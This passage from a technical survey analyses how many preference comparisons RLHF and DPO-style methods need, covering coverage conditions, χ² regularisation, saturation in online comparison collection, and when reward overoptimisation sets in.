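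Pessimism makes single-policy coverage enough for a fixed dataset. This is consistent with the theorem that Raheja and Pochhi report, in which DPO needs all-policy coverage, because DPO does not penalize uncertainty. For rewards in a fixed range, the pessimistic method needs on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. The upper bound also holds with any other policy in place of the optimal one, if Λ is calculated for that policy.

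With a neural network, the confidence set has no convenient formula. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is a rough substitute because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Later theory gives reasons to doubt that a KL penalty is strong enough for this.

### Why the rate depends on the objective

The factor 1/ε² comes from near-ties. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, it wins 52.5% of comparisons. After 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so the worse response wins the majority about 16% of the time. Halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same confidence, to 1,600. A greedy policy puts all its probability on whichever response looks better, so it loses the whole gap whenever it is wrong.

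The KL-regularised optimum doesn't jump in this way. A small error in the reward changes its probabilities only slightly, and near its maximum J is almost flat. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this into the first proof that the number of observations can grow as 1/(βε). The argument rests on an inequality of the form

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E[(r − r̂)²],

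where π̂ is the KL-regularised optimum for the fitted reward r̂. The expectation is over responses from a policy somewhere between π* and π̂. This is the general form of the argument for a 1/n rate that the 66-win sample illustrated.

The same paper gives a lower bound. For small ε and for β below 1/4, any method needs at least on the order of

log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

observations, where N is the number of reward functions it takes to come within ε of every function in the class. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the factor after log N is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for plain expected reward. The two terms in the minimum are equal when β = ε, and for smaller β the requirement is again 1/ε².

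A developer who cares about expected reward would want β small enough that π* is nearly as good as the best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and their rewards differ by Δ. The KL-regularised optimum then gives the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/β)), so its expected reward falls short of the best by Δ/(1 + e^(Δ/β)). This shortfall peaks at about 0.28β, when Δ is about 1.28β. To keep it below ε whatever the gap is, β can be at most about 3.6ε. The term 1/(βε) is then at least 0.28/ε², so the fast rate is lost. The saving in comparisons depends on accepting a policy designed to give worse responses some of the time.

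In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) show that for a fixed β, suboptimality on J falls like 1/√n until it is about as small as β, and only then like 1/n. With β = 0.05, a developer aiming for a suboptimality of 0.1 gets no benefit from the faster 1/n rate.

### How the coverage requirement weakened

The inequality above involves a policy that is not known in advance, because it lies between the unknown optimum and the learned policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues deal with this by requiring the data to cover every response. Their measure of coverage, D², suits reward models that generalise from one response to another. For any two reward functions in the class, one can divide their squared difference on a given response by their average squared difference on the data. D² for that response is the largest such ratio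 over all pairs. If it is large, two functions can give similar rewards on the data but different rewards for that response.

When each response to a prompt has its own free reward parameter, D² is one over the response's probability in the data. In the running example, where responses are drawn from the reference policy, D² is 5 for A and 1.25 for B. All-policy coverage uses the largest value, D²_max = 5. Single-policy coverage averages D² over the optimal policy's responses, which gives D²_opt = 3.7 at β = 0.5.

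*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces D²_max with D²_opt and keeps the fast rate. Its algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's fitted reward, so that with high probability it underestimates every reward. The penalty lowers a response's probability most where the underestimate is largest. Moving from π* towards π̂ therefore shifts probability away from responses with large errors, which can only reduce the average squared error. Because that error is largest at π*, the bound depends only on the optimal policy's coverage.

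The lower bound grows in proportion to C_max, the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, so some dependence on single-policy coverage is unavoidable. The bounds don't match exactly, because D²_opt and C_max can differ a great deal. In simulations with a linear reward, reference policies that concentrated on poor responses led to consistently larger suboptimality at the same n, as the theory predicts.

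Ji and colleagues close the gap between the upper and lower bounds in the simplest case, a *multi-armed bandit* with S prompts and A possible responses to each, where observing one response's reward gives no information about another's. Up to logarithmic factors, their bounds match for both strong and weak KL penalties. Earlier lower bounds lacked the factor A, which appears because, under a substantial penalty, the objective depends on the proportions in which the policy gives all the responses. The learner therefore has to estimate every reward, and the errors add up. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses each, C_max = 3, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1.2 million observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Free text would require an impractical number of observations, so reward models have to generalise across responses.

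A second result from 2026 uses a different penalty, *forward KL*, which averages log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) over the reference policy's responses and so penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives. With β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum in the running example still gives B 7.8% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under the usual KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first 1/(βε) rates for this objective. The earlier argument about moving from π* towards π̂ does not work for forward KL, so they use a different proof, still based on underestimating rewards. The slow rate returns as β shrinks, as it does for ordinary KL. Their lower bound uses a reference policy that covers every response equally, so it remains open how the number of observations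 must depend on coverage.

The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. The last four rows assume that β is large enough relative to ε for the fast rate to apply, except where the table shows a minimum.

| Objective and year | Coverage | Observations that suffice | Lower bound | Type of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, linear (2023) | single-policy | Λ²d/ε² | Λ²d/ε² | comparisons |
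| KL-regularised (2024) | all-policy | D²_max · log N/(βε) | log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) | direct rewards, extended to comparisons |
| KL-regularised (2025) | single-policy | D²_opt · log N/(βε) | C_max · log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) | direct rewards, extended to comparisons |
| KL-regularised, multi-armed bandit (2026) | single-policy | SA · C_max · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) | same | direct rewards only |
| Forward KL, multi-armed bandit (2026) | single-policy | SA · C_max²/(βε) | SA/(βε) | direct rewards only |

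The last column matters to anyone who trains on preferences, because theorems about direct rewards assume that the learner sees a noisy score for each response, such as a rating from 1 to 5. The 2024 paper extends its analysis to comparisons, but its method also collects fresh data during training. The 2025 paper obtains a similar 1/(βε) rate for a fixed set of comparisons, using a version of D² adapted to pairs. Neither 2026 result covers comparisons. For forward KL, the earlier comparison result cited in the 2026 paper has the slow 1/ε² rate. A comparison is a noisy observation of a reward gap, so the dependence on ε is probably the same as for direct rewards, but this is a guess.

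Ji and colleagues cite a proof that greedy sampling, which uses the fitted reward as it stands, without pessimism, needs on the order of e^(1/β) · log N/(βε) comparisons. The bound has no separate coverage constant because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the KL-regularised optimum can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

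### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, return to plain expected reward and to comparisons. They argue that overoptimisation, where a policy gets worse as training raises its fitted reward, is largely a fault of the algorithms rather than an inevitable result of having data that cover few responses.

They start with how errors on the dataset carry over to a new policy. Let e² be the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps on the dataset, and let C be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, as in the original definition of coverage. The average error on the policy's responses is then at most of order √(C · e²). The *χ² divergence* between the two policies equals (C − 1)/2, so it measures this magnification directly. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio and grows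 much more slowly. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1/1,000, C is 1,000 but the KL divergence is only 6.9. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.35, which a modest overestimate of the reward can outweigh. A χ² penalty with the same weight would be about 25.

A second example with four responses shows the consequence. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between responses from the reference policy. The reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000, and a filler response with reward 0 otherwise. The reward class contains only two functions. The true one gives reward 1 to the first rare response and 0 to the second, and the other swaps these two rewards.

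About 13.5% of the time, neither rare response appears in the dataset. The two functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 would put 96% of its probability on the worthless rare response, for an expected reward of 0.02, far below the reference policy's 0.25. No method can find the good rare response from such data. But the safe response is well covered, with C = 2, so a good method should come close to its reward of 0.5.

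A larger β reduces the damage but leaves more probability on the filler. In a more elaborate version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that for every choice of β, DPO's suboptimality relative to the safe response shrinks only like 1/log n, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves it. They also find that a popular fix, adding a term that rewards the policy for imitating the reference policy's responses, fails in the same way unless the class of policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

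### χ²-preference optimisation

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, *χ²-preference optimisation* (χPO), adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, each with weight β. The DPO derivation then goes through almost unchanged. At the optimum of the new objective, the reward equals β times (z + log z), plus a constant for each prompt, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The constant cancels as before, so the only change to the DPO loss is to replace

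log z by z + log z

for both the winner and the loser. Huang and colleagues also clip the resulting margin to a fixed range. The KL term has to stay because under a χ² penalty alone the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails.

The additional z heavily penalises large departures from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β), while the new optimum multiplies it by at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are 485 million and 21. In the example with the rare responses, χPO starts from the same wrong reward function but gives the worthless response only 0.5% of the time and the safe one more than 99% of the time.

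Caution lowers performance when the fitted reward is right. In the running example with β = 0.5 and unlimited data, χPO gives A with probability 0.38, compared with 0.65 for DPO. However, χPO can use a smaller β because it relies less on β for protection against errors.

The guarantee is about expected reward. Suppose the class Π of policies contains the optimum of the new objective, and the rewards that the policies imply stay within a bounded range. With a suitable β and with probability 1 − δ, χPO then comes within ε of any chosen policy's expected reward after on the order of

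C · log(|Π|/δ)/ε²

comparisons, times a factor for the range of the rewards. Here C is the coverage of the chosen policy alone. Choosing the reference policy itself, for which C = 1, shows that with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

The bound does not depend on the learned policy's own coverage, C, because the penalty limits how much errors can inflate that policy's value. Errors can add about e√C and the penalty subtracts about βC, so the net inflation is at most about e²/(4β) for any C. A KL penalty grows too slowly with C to limit the inflation this way.

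Setting β is hard because its ideal value depends on C, the unknown coverage of the policy one hopes to match. Setting β proportional to 1/√n works without knowing C, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with C² instead of C. The theorem also depends on the Bradley-Terry model, because single-policy coverage isn't enough for Nash learning.

They tested χPO on summaries of online posts. The table shows win rates in per cent.

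| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, which is the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO helps when β is small or training runs long, which is where the theory predicts that DPO will overoptimise. Someone who already stops DPO after one pass with a moderate β may gain little from switching. Long training can also hurt χPO, whose win rate fell to 48.0% after four passes at β = 0.05.

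Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) change the objective as well as the algorithm. They define suboptimality in terms of expected reward minus β times a χ² penalty, and prove that on the order of log N/(βε) observations then suffice, without pessimism or any coverage condition. In their simulations, the reference policy's coverage made little difference once the sample was fairly large. But this objective already rules out policies far from the reference policy, so it avoids the coverage problem by changing the target. A developer who wants high expected reward still has to make β small, and the bound grows as β shrinks.

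### Putting in numbers

Suppose a developer wants χPO to come within ε = 0.05 of the best policy's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability 95%. Take C = 2.3, the coverage of the KL-regularised optimum in the running example, and set the theorem's unstated constants to 1. Training adjusts only the 4,096 weights in the last layer of a small language model, each stored in 16 bits. There are then 2^65,536 possible policies, and log(|Π|/δ) is about 45,400. The estimate is

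n ≈ 2.3 × 45,400/0.0025, or about 42 million comparisons.

At the prices Lambert gives, that would cost at least $42 million with human labels, or up to about $420,000 with AI labels. If training adjusts all 7 billion of the model's weights, the same formula gives about 70 trillion comparisons. Both figures leave out the factor for the reward range, which would multiply them by at least 55. By contrast, Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs.

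Most of the discrepancy probably comes from log|Π|. Counting bits treats every setting of the weights as a separate hypothesis that the data must rule out. But many settings give nearly the same policy, and training would never reach most of the others. The relevant number is how many meaningfully different reward functions or policies training could produce, and nobody knows how to measure that for a language model.

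Coverage is no easier to estimate. The formula uses the C of the optimal policy, which depends on the true reward. For a policy that a developer already has, the developer can compute both probabilities in the ratio for any sampled response, but a few rare responses with enormous ratios can dominate the average, and a sample may well miss them. The KL divergence is much easier to estimate, and C is always at least e^KL. A policy at a KL divergence of 10 from the reference policy has a C of at least 22,000, which raises the smaller estimate from 42 million comparisons to about 400 billion.

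A linear reward with frozen features is the exception. Σ comes from the dataset and the average features come from a policy's responses, so a developer can compute Λ for any policy they have. They can then use Λ to compare datasets, since one with half the Λ needs about a quarter as many comparisons for the same guarantee relative to that policy. They must still assume that the frozen features can express the true reward.

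## Choosing which comparisons to collect during training

The coverage of a fixed dataset cannot improve once collection ends, so many developers collect comparisons *online*, in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses, people or an AI judge compare them, and the policy trains on the results before generating the next batch. The developer can then choose which responses to compare next, which matters because one comparison can be much more informative than another that costs the same.

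### Saturation

When annotators compare an excellent answer with a terrible one, the winner is almost certain, so the result gives little information about the size of the gap between the answers' rewards. Theorists call this loss of information *saturation*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it depends on σ'(gap), the slope of the logistic curve at that gap. The number of comparisons needed to estimate a gap to a given accuracy is proportional to 1/σ'(gap), which equals e^gap + 2 + e^(−gap).

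| Reward gap | Better response wins | 1/σ'(gap) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, with rewards 6 and 5, and a poor one with reward 0. If annotators compare the good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons put that win rate two standard errors from an even split. If they instead compare each good response with the poor one, the win rates are 99.75% and 99.33%, and separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 4,100 comparisons in total.

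Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain how saturation affected earlier bounds. Comparisons directly limit the error in predicted win probabilities, and earlier proofs divide this error by the slope of the logistic curve to bound the error in rewards. Because the gap between two rewards could be as wide as the whole range of rewards, R, the proofs use the smallest possible slope, σ'(R), and the bound grows like e^R. Researchers had conjectured that this exponential growth might be unavoidable.

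Some algorithms do run into saturation in practice. Several draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better than the reference policy, it wins almost every comparison, even if it is still far from optimal. Chen and colleagues tested this with repeated rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the win rate against the reference policy was about 87% whether the second response in each training pair came from the current policy or the reference policy. But the average reward was −3.35 when it came from the current policy and −4.09 when it came from the reference policy, and with reference responses the distribution of rewards hardly changed in the third round.

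### Regret and the eluder dimension

Theorists study online collection as a *dueling bandit* problem. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two responses to a prompt and observes which one wins. *Regret* is how far the learner's choices fall short of the best available, summed over all rounds. Some papers count the shortfall of both responses, while others count only that of the better response or of the one from the trained policy. The shortfall can be measured in expected reward or in the KL-regularised objective J.

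A regret bound also gives a guarantee for the final policy. If the learner picks that policy at random from its T policies, its expected suboptimality is the regret divided by T. Regret of d√T, for example, gives suboptimality ε after d²/ε² comparisons. This conversion squares any factor that multiplies √T, so a factor of about 22,000 in the regret multiplies the number of comparisons by about 485 million.

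The regret itself matters when a company collects comparisons by showing pairs of responses to its users, because poor responses make the product worse for them. If paid annotators compare the responses instead, poor ones do no harm, and only the quality of the final policy matters.

Most algorithms for this problem rely on *optimism*, the opposite of the pessimism that works for fixed datasets. The learner favours responses that would be excellent under some reward function that still fits the data. Either such a response is good and regret is small, or the comparison can rule out the reward function that made it look good.

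The *eluder dimension* measures how long this process of elimination can take. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each pair, some two reward functions nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on that one. For a linear reward with d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, because d independent reward gaps determine all the others. If the reward of each response can vary independently, it is about the number of responses. For the reward functions that a large neural network can represent, it may be very large.

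### Exploring by win rate

Chen and colleagues gave the first online algorithm whose guarantee grows polynomially with the reward range. Their method, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals. Within each interval, a fixed policy called the *sampler* supplies the second response in every pair.

1. The first sampler is the reference policy.
2. In each round, the current policy gives one response and the sampler gives the other, and an annotator picks the winner.
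3. The policy maximises the DPO likelihood plus a bonus for its predicted win rate against the sampler. This bonus makes the policy optimistic about win rates, where earlier methods were optimistic about rewards.
4. At the end of the interval, one of the policies from that interval, picked at random, becomes the next sampler.

Within an interval, the theorem limits how far the policy's win rate against the sampler falls short of the optimal policy's. A policy can nearly match the optimal win rate and still have a much lower reward, but only while the sampler is poor. Suppose the sampler's reward is 8 below the best, and each interval brings the win rate to within 5 percentage points of the optimal policy's. The optimal policy wins 99.97% of the time, so the trained policy must win about 95%, which requires a reward 2.9 above the sampler's. Using each trained policy as the next sampler reduces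 the reward shortfall from 8 to 5.1, then 2.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Getting within 0.2 of the best reward using only the original sampler would require a win rate within 0.007 percentage points of the optimal policy's.

After about R intervals, the final policy comes within ε of the best expected reward, using on the order of

d · R⁷ · log N/ε²

comparisons in total, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. This is a guarantee for the final policy, so it doesn't limit the regret from using poor samplers early on. The seventh power is also large. With R = 5, R⁷ is 78,000, while the exponential factor it replaces, e^(2R) after the conversion from regret, is only 22,000. With R = 10, the figures are 10 million and 485 million. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features. A logistic function of a linear reward doesn't have this form in the same features,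 so this d can't simply be read off a linear reward model.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model as annotator, three rounds of SE-POPO gave a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts. Ordinary DPO with fresh data reached 72.4%, and XPO, an earlier optimistic method, reached 73.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that adjusts for length, SE-POPO scored 40.1%, DPO 36.1% and XPO 38.2%. Chen and colleagues omitted part of the bonus in these experiments because computing it requires slow sampling during training. They show that the theory still holds without it if β is small enough, but point out that the remaining bonus encourages longer responses.

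### Choosing both responses together

Two algorithms from September 2026 limit regret in reward during collection, for general classes of reward functions. In each round, both fit a reward r̂ and form a confidence set of plausible reward functions, as the pessimistic method does for a fixed dataset. In GINOP, which Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, introduced, the learner picks the pair of responses A and B with the highest value of

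r̂(A) + r̂(B) + ω(A, B),

where ω(A, B) is the largest disagreement among these plausible functions about the reward gap between A and B.

Suppose three responses have fitted rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The plausible reward functions disagree by up to 0.3 about the gap between the first and second responses, and by up to 1.4 about the gap between the first and third. Comparing the first and second scores 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 4.1, while comparing the first and third scores 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 3.9, so GINOP compares the two responses with the highest fitted rewards. If the disagreement about the first and third rose to 1.7, their score would be 4.2 and GINOP would compare them instead. Comparing the first response with itself scores 4.0, because the gap is always zero and there is no uncertainty to add.

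SI-CDB, introduced by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, chooses the responses one after the other. The first response, A, has the highest fitted reward. The learner then searches over every possible opponent B and every plausible reward function r for the highest value of

r̂(B) + 2 · [(r(B) − r(A)) − (r̂(B) − r̂(A))].

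The term in brackets is how much better B could be, relative to A, than the fitted reward predicts. If the plausible functions lie symmetrically around r̂, ω(A, B) is twice this term. The two rules then rank opponents for A the same way, but GINOP can also choose a pair that doesn't include A.

Both analyses count the shortfall of both responses in the regret, which GINOP averages and SI-CDB sums. Zhang and colleagues explain that the proof depends on counting both. If both responses are nearly optimal, the gap between them must be small, so the comparison is far from saturated. A learner that compares the best response with a terrible one has no regret on the first response but still learns almost nothing.

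The theorems for linear rewards with d features show what this achieves. Let κ be the largest value that 1/σ'(gap) can take, and let rewards lie between −B and B. Without logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are

- κ · d√T for earlier linear methods,
- d√T + κ · d³ for GINOP,
- d√(BT) + κ² · d²B² for SI-CDB.

In both new bounds, κ no longer multiplies √T. The GINOP bound's leading term matches a known lower bound for linear rewards, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. But this applies when T is very large. At smaller T, the second term can dominate, because it accounts for early rounds in which the learner knows too little to avoid saturated pairs.

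The next table converts the bounds into the number of comparisons for an average shortfall of 0.1 with d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Largest reward gap | Earlier linear methods | GINOP | SI-CDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 910,000 | 95,000 | 91,000 |
| 5 | 230 million | 1.5 million | 140 million |
| 10 | 4.9 trillion | 220 million | 12 trillion |

The second term determines every entry in the last two columns. The leading term alone would require only 10,000 comparisons for GINOP and at most 50,000 for SI-CDB. At a gap of 10, SI-CDB has a worse bound than the earlier methods, but its bound becomes better than theirs as the target shortfall shrinks. For GINOP with a largest gap of 5, the leading term exceeds the second term only when the target shortfall is below about 0.0007.

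These are upper bounds, so the algorithms may do much better. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 possible responses, GINOP had lower regret than most competitors, and the one that came close was also designed to avoid κ. It is still unknown whether large early regret is unavoidable. A developer therefore can't use either theorem to justify a small dataset when rewards range widely.

For nonlinear rewards, both papers also had to change the definition of the eluder dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a proof that the usual version grows with κ even when the reward is linear. Their replacement weights each squared error by σ' at the true gap, so errors that are hard to detect from a comparison count for little.

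### Greedy sampling

A strong KL penalty can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the learner fits a reward to all comparisons so far and computes the KL-regularised optimal policy for that reward. That policy generates the first response in the next pair, and the reference policy generates the second. The method uses no bonus for uncertainty.

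With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL-regularised optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy, so every response the reference policy can give keeps appearing in the data. Without the KL penalty, a greedy learner could settle on one response after a few unlucky comparisons and never try the others again.

Wu and colleagues proved that regret on J then grows only like log T, times the eluder dimension and a factor exponential in 1/β. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. For Bradley-Terry preferences, their bound is of order

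(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The argument is simplest when the learner observes rewards directly. As in the offline proof of the fast rate, the regret in each round is bounded by the squared error of the fitted reward under an intermediate policy. The data limit the total squared error under the earlier policies. Each of those policies covers the intermediate one up to a factor of e^(2/β), so the squared error in round t is at most of order e^(2/β)/t. Summing 1/t over all T rounds gives log T.

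Wang and colleagues also prove that optimistic exploration has regret of about the smaller of D/β and √(DT), where D is the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has the better bound only if D exceeds roughly e^(2/β) · log T. With a million rounds, this threshold is about 100 at β = 1, 750 at β = 0.5 and 6.7 billion at β = 0.1. In a small simulation with direct rewards, greedy sampling had lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, and optimistic exploration had lower regret under a very weak one. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with comparisons at β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic exploration.

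These results avoid saturation by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. No reward gap then exceeds 1 and 1/σ'(gap) never exceeds 5.1, so comparing with the reference policy does little harm. With a wider range R, the ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy can reach e^(R/β), and the second response may lose almost every time. Their regret also differs from that in the GINOP and SI-CDB theorems, because it counts only the first response's policy and measures its shortfall on J.

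### On-policy against offline collection

The simplest online method is *on-policy DPO*. The current policy generates both responses in each pair, DPO updates the policy on this new batch, and the updated policy generates the next batch. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why this can outperform training on a fixed dataset. They consider policies of the form π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ is a known list of features and the length of θ is at most R. They measure error as the distance between the learned θ and the θ that gives the KL-regularised optimum.

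Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies. C is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the features vary at most C times as much under the optimal policy as under the policy that generates the data. Kim and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from pairs generated by the reference policy, there are problems on which it needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach error ε. For on-policy DPO, the total is of order

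the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline bound is 100,000 comparisons and the on-policy total is about 3,900, ignoring constants. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, which refers to the factor multiplying C. The total for on-policy DPO still grows as 1/ε², but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies that term.

Coverage improves as the policy improves. Let r be the policy's distance from the optimum. In the worst case, C can be as large as e^(2r), which is 403 at r = 3 but only 7.4 at r = 1. Suppose each batch reduces r² to C/179. Starting from r = 3, the first batch reduces r to 1.5. The second batch is collected from this better policy, with C = 20, and reduces r to 0.33. Two more batches reduce it to 0.10 and then 0.08. Four batches of the same size from the reference policy would leave r at 0.75. This advantage depends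 on the first batch being large enough to improve coverage.

Based on this calculation, Kim and colleagues also recommend collecting large batches of comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision. They also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed *optimal design*, a distribution of prompts and responses chosen to keep the largest prediction error small. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on C. However, computing the design requires known features and a separate optimisation for every prompt.

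Saturation also affects this theory. The comparison of totals assumes that β is about 1/R, which keeps reward gaps below about 2. Without this assumption, the on-policy bound gains a factor of up to e^(4βR), or about 22,000 if gaps can reach 5. Kim and colleagues note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of 4.9 billion, which makes it too loose to be useful.

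The experiments agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing better responses. For text summarisation, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for five on-policy rounds, with a larger reward model as the judge. The offline version made five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy version improved far more, while the offline one stopped improving or got worse after the first pass. For general chat, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 score was 32.0% before training, 41.3% after three offline passes and 45.4% after three on-policy rounds. In both tests, the on-policy version received new labels every round, so it learned from several times as many distinct comparisons.

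### How the sampler affects DPO's convergence

The choice of pairs also affects how quickly DPO can fit the preferences, even with unlimited data. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study this in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, assuming exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for each response. They measure how far the DPO margin is from the true reward gap. If training samples both responses uniformly, this error is at most 0.588^T after T updates, and they prove that uniform sampling can't do fundamentally better.

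The alternative mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which one response probably has a high reward and the other a low one. Under this mixture, a pair with reward gap g gets a weight proportional to e^g + 2 + e^(−g), which equals 1/σ'(g). This weight compensates for the smaller gradient from wide-gap pairs and cancels the main part of the error at each step. Since the true reward is unknown, the practical version uses the reward implied by the current policy. Its error after T updates is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five updates, this bound is 0.0000002, while the earlier bound is 0.07.

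This sampler favours wide gaps, despite the advice to avoid saturated comparisons, because exact gradients contain no noise. A wide gap then only makes the gradient smaller, and sampling the pair more often makes up for that. With real labels, each additional comparison of this kind costs money and adds little information. The sampler also stays close to uniform, because rewards between 0 and 1 keep the weights between 4 and 5.1.

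With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls quickly to about 14 times the noise level, and the practical sampler must also reject some wide-gap pairs. They leave open whether uniform sampling must do worse with noisy gradients. In language-model tests, an adapted version outperformed ordinary DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset and by 5.4% on a set of general prompts.

### The cost of searching over plausible rewards

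Greedy sampling and on-policy DPO require only generating responses and fitting a model to the results. Optimistic algorithms such as GINOP and SI-CDB must also search in every round through all reward functions that still fit the data. As with pessimism, this search has a convenient formula for linear rewards but not for large neural networks. For a network, the search would have to find weights that fit nearly all past comparisons but whose predictions differ as much as possible on a new pair.

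The number of possible responses is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so a developer can score only a small sample of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations, such as alternating between improving the response and improving the reward function, but their guarantee assumes an exact search. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also leave efficient computation for general reward classes to future work.

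Chen and colleagues point out that several earlier papers with optimistic guarantees ran their experiments on simplified versions of the algorithms they analysed. Wu and colleagues found one optimistic method too difficult to implement for general preferences, even in a simulation with six possible responses, so they replaced its search with a small tournament among responses sampled from the current policy.

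## Setting how far to optimise for the amount of data

The fitted reward r̂ contains errors no matter how a developer collects comparisons, so overoptimisation remains a risk. The true reward usually rises at first, then flattens or falls while the fitted reward keeps rising, so the developer has to decide how far to optimise. A *divergence budget* K limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A developer can stay within it by stopping early or by choosing a large enough β.

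### How true reward peaks

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. The reference policy gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their fitted rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The fitted reward ranks the two common responses correctly but is highest for the rare one, which is the worst. The table shows the KL-regularised optimum for this fitted reward as β shrinks.

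| β | KL divergence | Average fitted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first, optimisation mainly moves probability from the second response to the first, which is an improvement. Once the second response has almost no probability left, the fitted reward can rise further only if probability moves from the best response to the worst.

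Real training runs can follow the same course. In one run from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions by training on scores from a written marking scheme instead of comparisons. On a separate set of questions, the proxy score rose to 72%. The gold score, which stands in for true quality, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600.

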